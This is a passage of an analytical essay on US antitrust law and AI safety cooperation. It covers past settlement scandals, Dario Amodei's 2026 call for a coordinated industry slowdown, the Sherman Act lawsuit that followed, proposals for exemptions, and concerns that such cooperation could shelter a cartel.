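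The defendant must also disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except for talks solely between its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department. Under this rule, AT&T would have had to disclose that it drafted the Defense Secretary's letter. Price's conversation with Brownell might have stayed private if Price counted as one of AT&T's lawyers in the case.

Supporters of the act cited the 1956 AT&T decree as one example, but a newer scandal did more to get it passed. In 1971 the Nixon administration settled three merger cases against the conglomerate ITT and let it keep a large insurance company. The next year newspapers reported that ITT had promised up to $400,000 towards the Republican convention. Congress might well have passed the act without the AT&T decree.

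In 1982 Greene used the act to withhold approval of the AT&T settlement until the parties agreed to changes, such as letting the local companies keep the Yellow Pages and sell telephone equipment. Few judges have been as demanding. In 1995 a judge rejected a settlement with Microsoft as too weak, and the appeals court reversed him for looking beyond the government's complaint. Congress told judges in 2004 to examine settlements more closely, but they still approve nearly all of them. The act also does not apply when the government drops a case, as it did with IBM in 1982.

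A 2025 settlement shows how little the act can do once a deal is under way. In January the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks, another maker of networking equipment, for $14 billion. It settled in June, days before the trial, with HPE agreeing to sell a small business and license some of Juniper's software. Axios reported that intelligence officials had favoured the merger because it would help an American company compete with China's Huawei, an argument similar to AT&T's. In July the department dismissed two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, publicly blamed lobbyists for the settlement and urged the court to look into it.

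The judge let a group of states join the case that November, but the companies had completed the merger on 2 July. Woodward, the Justice Department official who had a leading role in approving the merger, has since taken charge of antitrust enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *Stanley Woodward Reportedly Assumes Leadership of DOJ Antitrust Division*.

States can limit the effect of a weak federal settlement more effectively by pursuing their own claims. In early 2026 the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, on terms that critics considered far too generous. A group of states continued the case, and in April a jury found that the company had broken the law, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported. An AI company that won over the federal government with its safety research might still face claims from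 the states.

### Can rivals cooperate on safety?

AI companies have linked safety and antitrust most openly when asking to work together. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI slowdown*. Amodei was asking for separate companies to be able to act together, whereas AT&T wanted to avoid being broken up.

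Sharing a newly discovered flaw carries little legal risk, because it doesn't limit what anybody sells. Joint testing carries somewhat more risk if the companies reveal their plans to one another. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only those already available to the public. Fear of regulators might explain that limit, as Felstead (2026) suggested in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, though few companies want to show a rival their next product anyway.

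An agreement to slow down is the riskiest, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output. The risk depends heavily on the design, as Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, showed by going through four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed in 2023. In each, developers stop work on a type of model when tests find that it has dangerous abilities:

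| Version | What the developers commit to | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to test models, report failures to one another and stop | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells them all to stop when any model fails | Uncertain |
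| Legal requirement | Nothing, because the law orders them to stop | None |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Felstead thought even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it could raise this problem, since the other project would presumably have to agree.

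Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, without waiting for a contract between the companies. They argued that the companies had agreed to slow down when the heads of the other three endorsed Amodei's call on the day he made it. They also argued that subscribers would get less for their money. Their complaint states that antitrust law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

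*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case on public statements and that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Those statements may not be enough. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just companies behaving alike, and several executives can support slower development without promising one another anything. But a company that loses an antitrust case must normally pay three times the damage it caused, so lawyers may advise companies against cooperation that would probably be legal.

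### Existing protections and proposed ones

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives companies some protection. Courts must judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance can be liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. The act does not cover agreements to restrict output, so it helps with joint testing but not with an agreement to slow development.

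In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and in 2015 Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law. The exemption probably covers some warnings about AI-assisted hacking. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

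The agencies' general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors would also have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, complained that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*.

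Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, replied in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that the agencies should normally leave joint safety testing and technical standards alone. Abbott worried that vague rules would discourage useful work. According to aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, the research group ICLE suggested protecting joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. That would help small developers but probably not the leading ones, whose combined share is probably much higher.

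Others want Congress to act. Felstead proposed amending the research act to permit temporary limits on output, subject to review, when companies can link them to a specific danger. A July 2026 bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt AI companies that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, not just conversations.

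### What do the agencies say?

FTC chair Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said the regulation would keep out newcomers while the exemption would let established companies cooperate, and stressed that this was his personal opinion.

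Woodward was friendlier, saying that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI and offering a meeting to any leading developer that wanted one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that none had asked for one as of 17 September. The lack of requests makes it harder to believe that antitrust law was the main obstacle. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk.

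Former Biden administration officials agreed that existing law was enough. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the cybersecurity guidance is a poor model for a slowdown because it covered technical warnings, not decisions about when to release a product. New guidance would also not bind private plaintiffs or the states, though a judge might find it persuasive.

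The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a group of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One thought even guidance should not let officials trade competition for safety, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and the agencies know little about safety.

### Could an exemption shelter a cartel?

Critics think the companies want protection from competition more than permission to be careful. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". If the leading companies all slow down together, none loses its place, and each saves the money it would have spent trying to overtake the others.

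Two past cases give the critics some support. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, by agreeing that no company would install a device before the rest. The car makers settled without admitting it. In the 1980s makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring argued that a rival's plastic pipe was a fire hazard. They recruited 230 people to vote at a meeting on the national electrical code, and narrowly kept the plastic pipe out of it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let the rival's damages stand.

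Supporters of cooperation have proposed safeguards against this. Abbott would withhold protection from any agreement on prices, output, wages or customers, and from entry rules with no technical justification. He also suggested that independent administrators handle sensitive information so that rivals never see it. These are good safeguards for joint testing, but they do not solve the problem of a slowdown, which is by design an agreement on output.

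An outsider would need to decide when a slowdown began and ended. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questioned how independent they would be, and reported that Anthropic was paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a developer for that much money has a reason to please it. A public body could instead pay the evaluators, publish the tests in advance, and let any developer take part on the same terms.

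The legally simplest solution is for Congress to order developers to stop when a model fails certain tests, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei wrote that regulating all the leading American developers would be the most effective way to slow down. Regulation would not satisfy Ferguson, who fears that the established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Antitrust law would not stop them from trying, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together, even if they hope to harm a rival.
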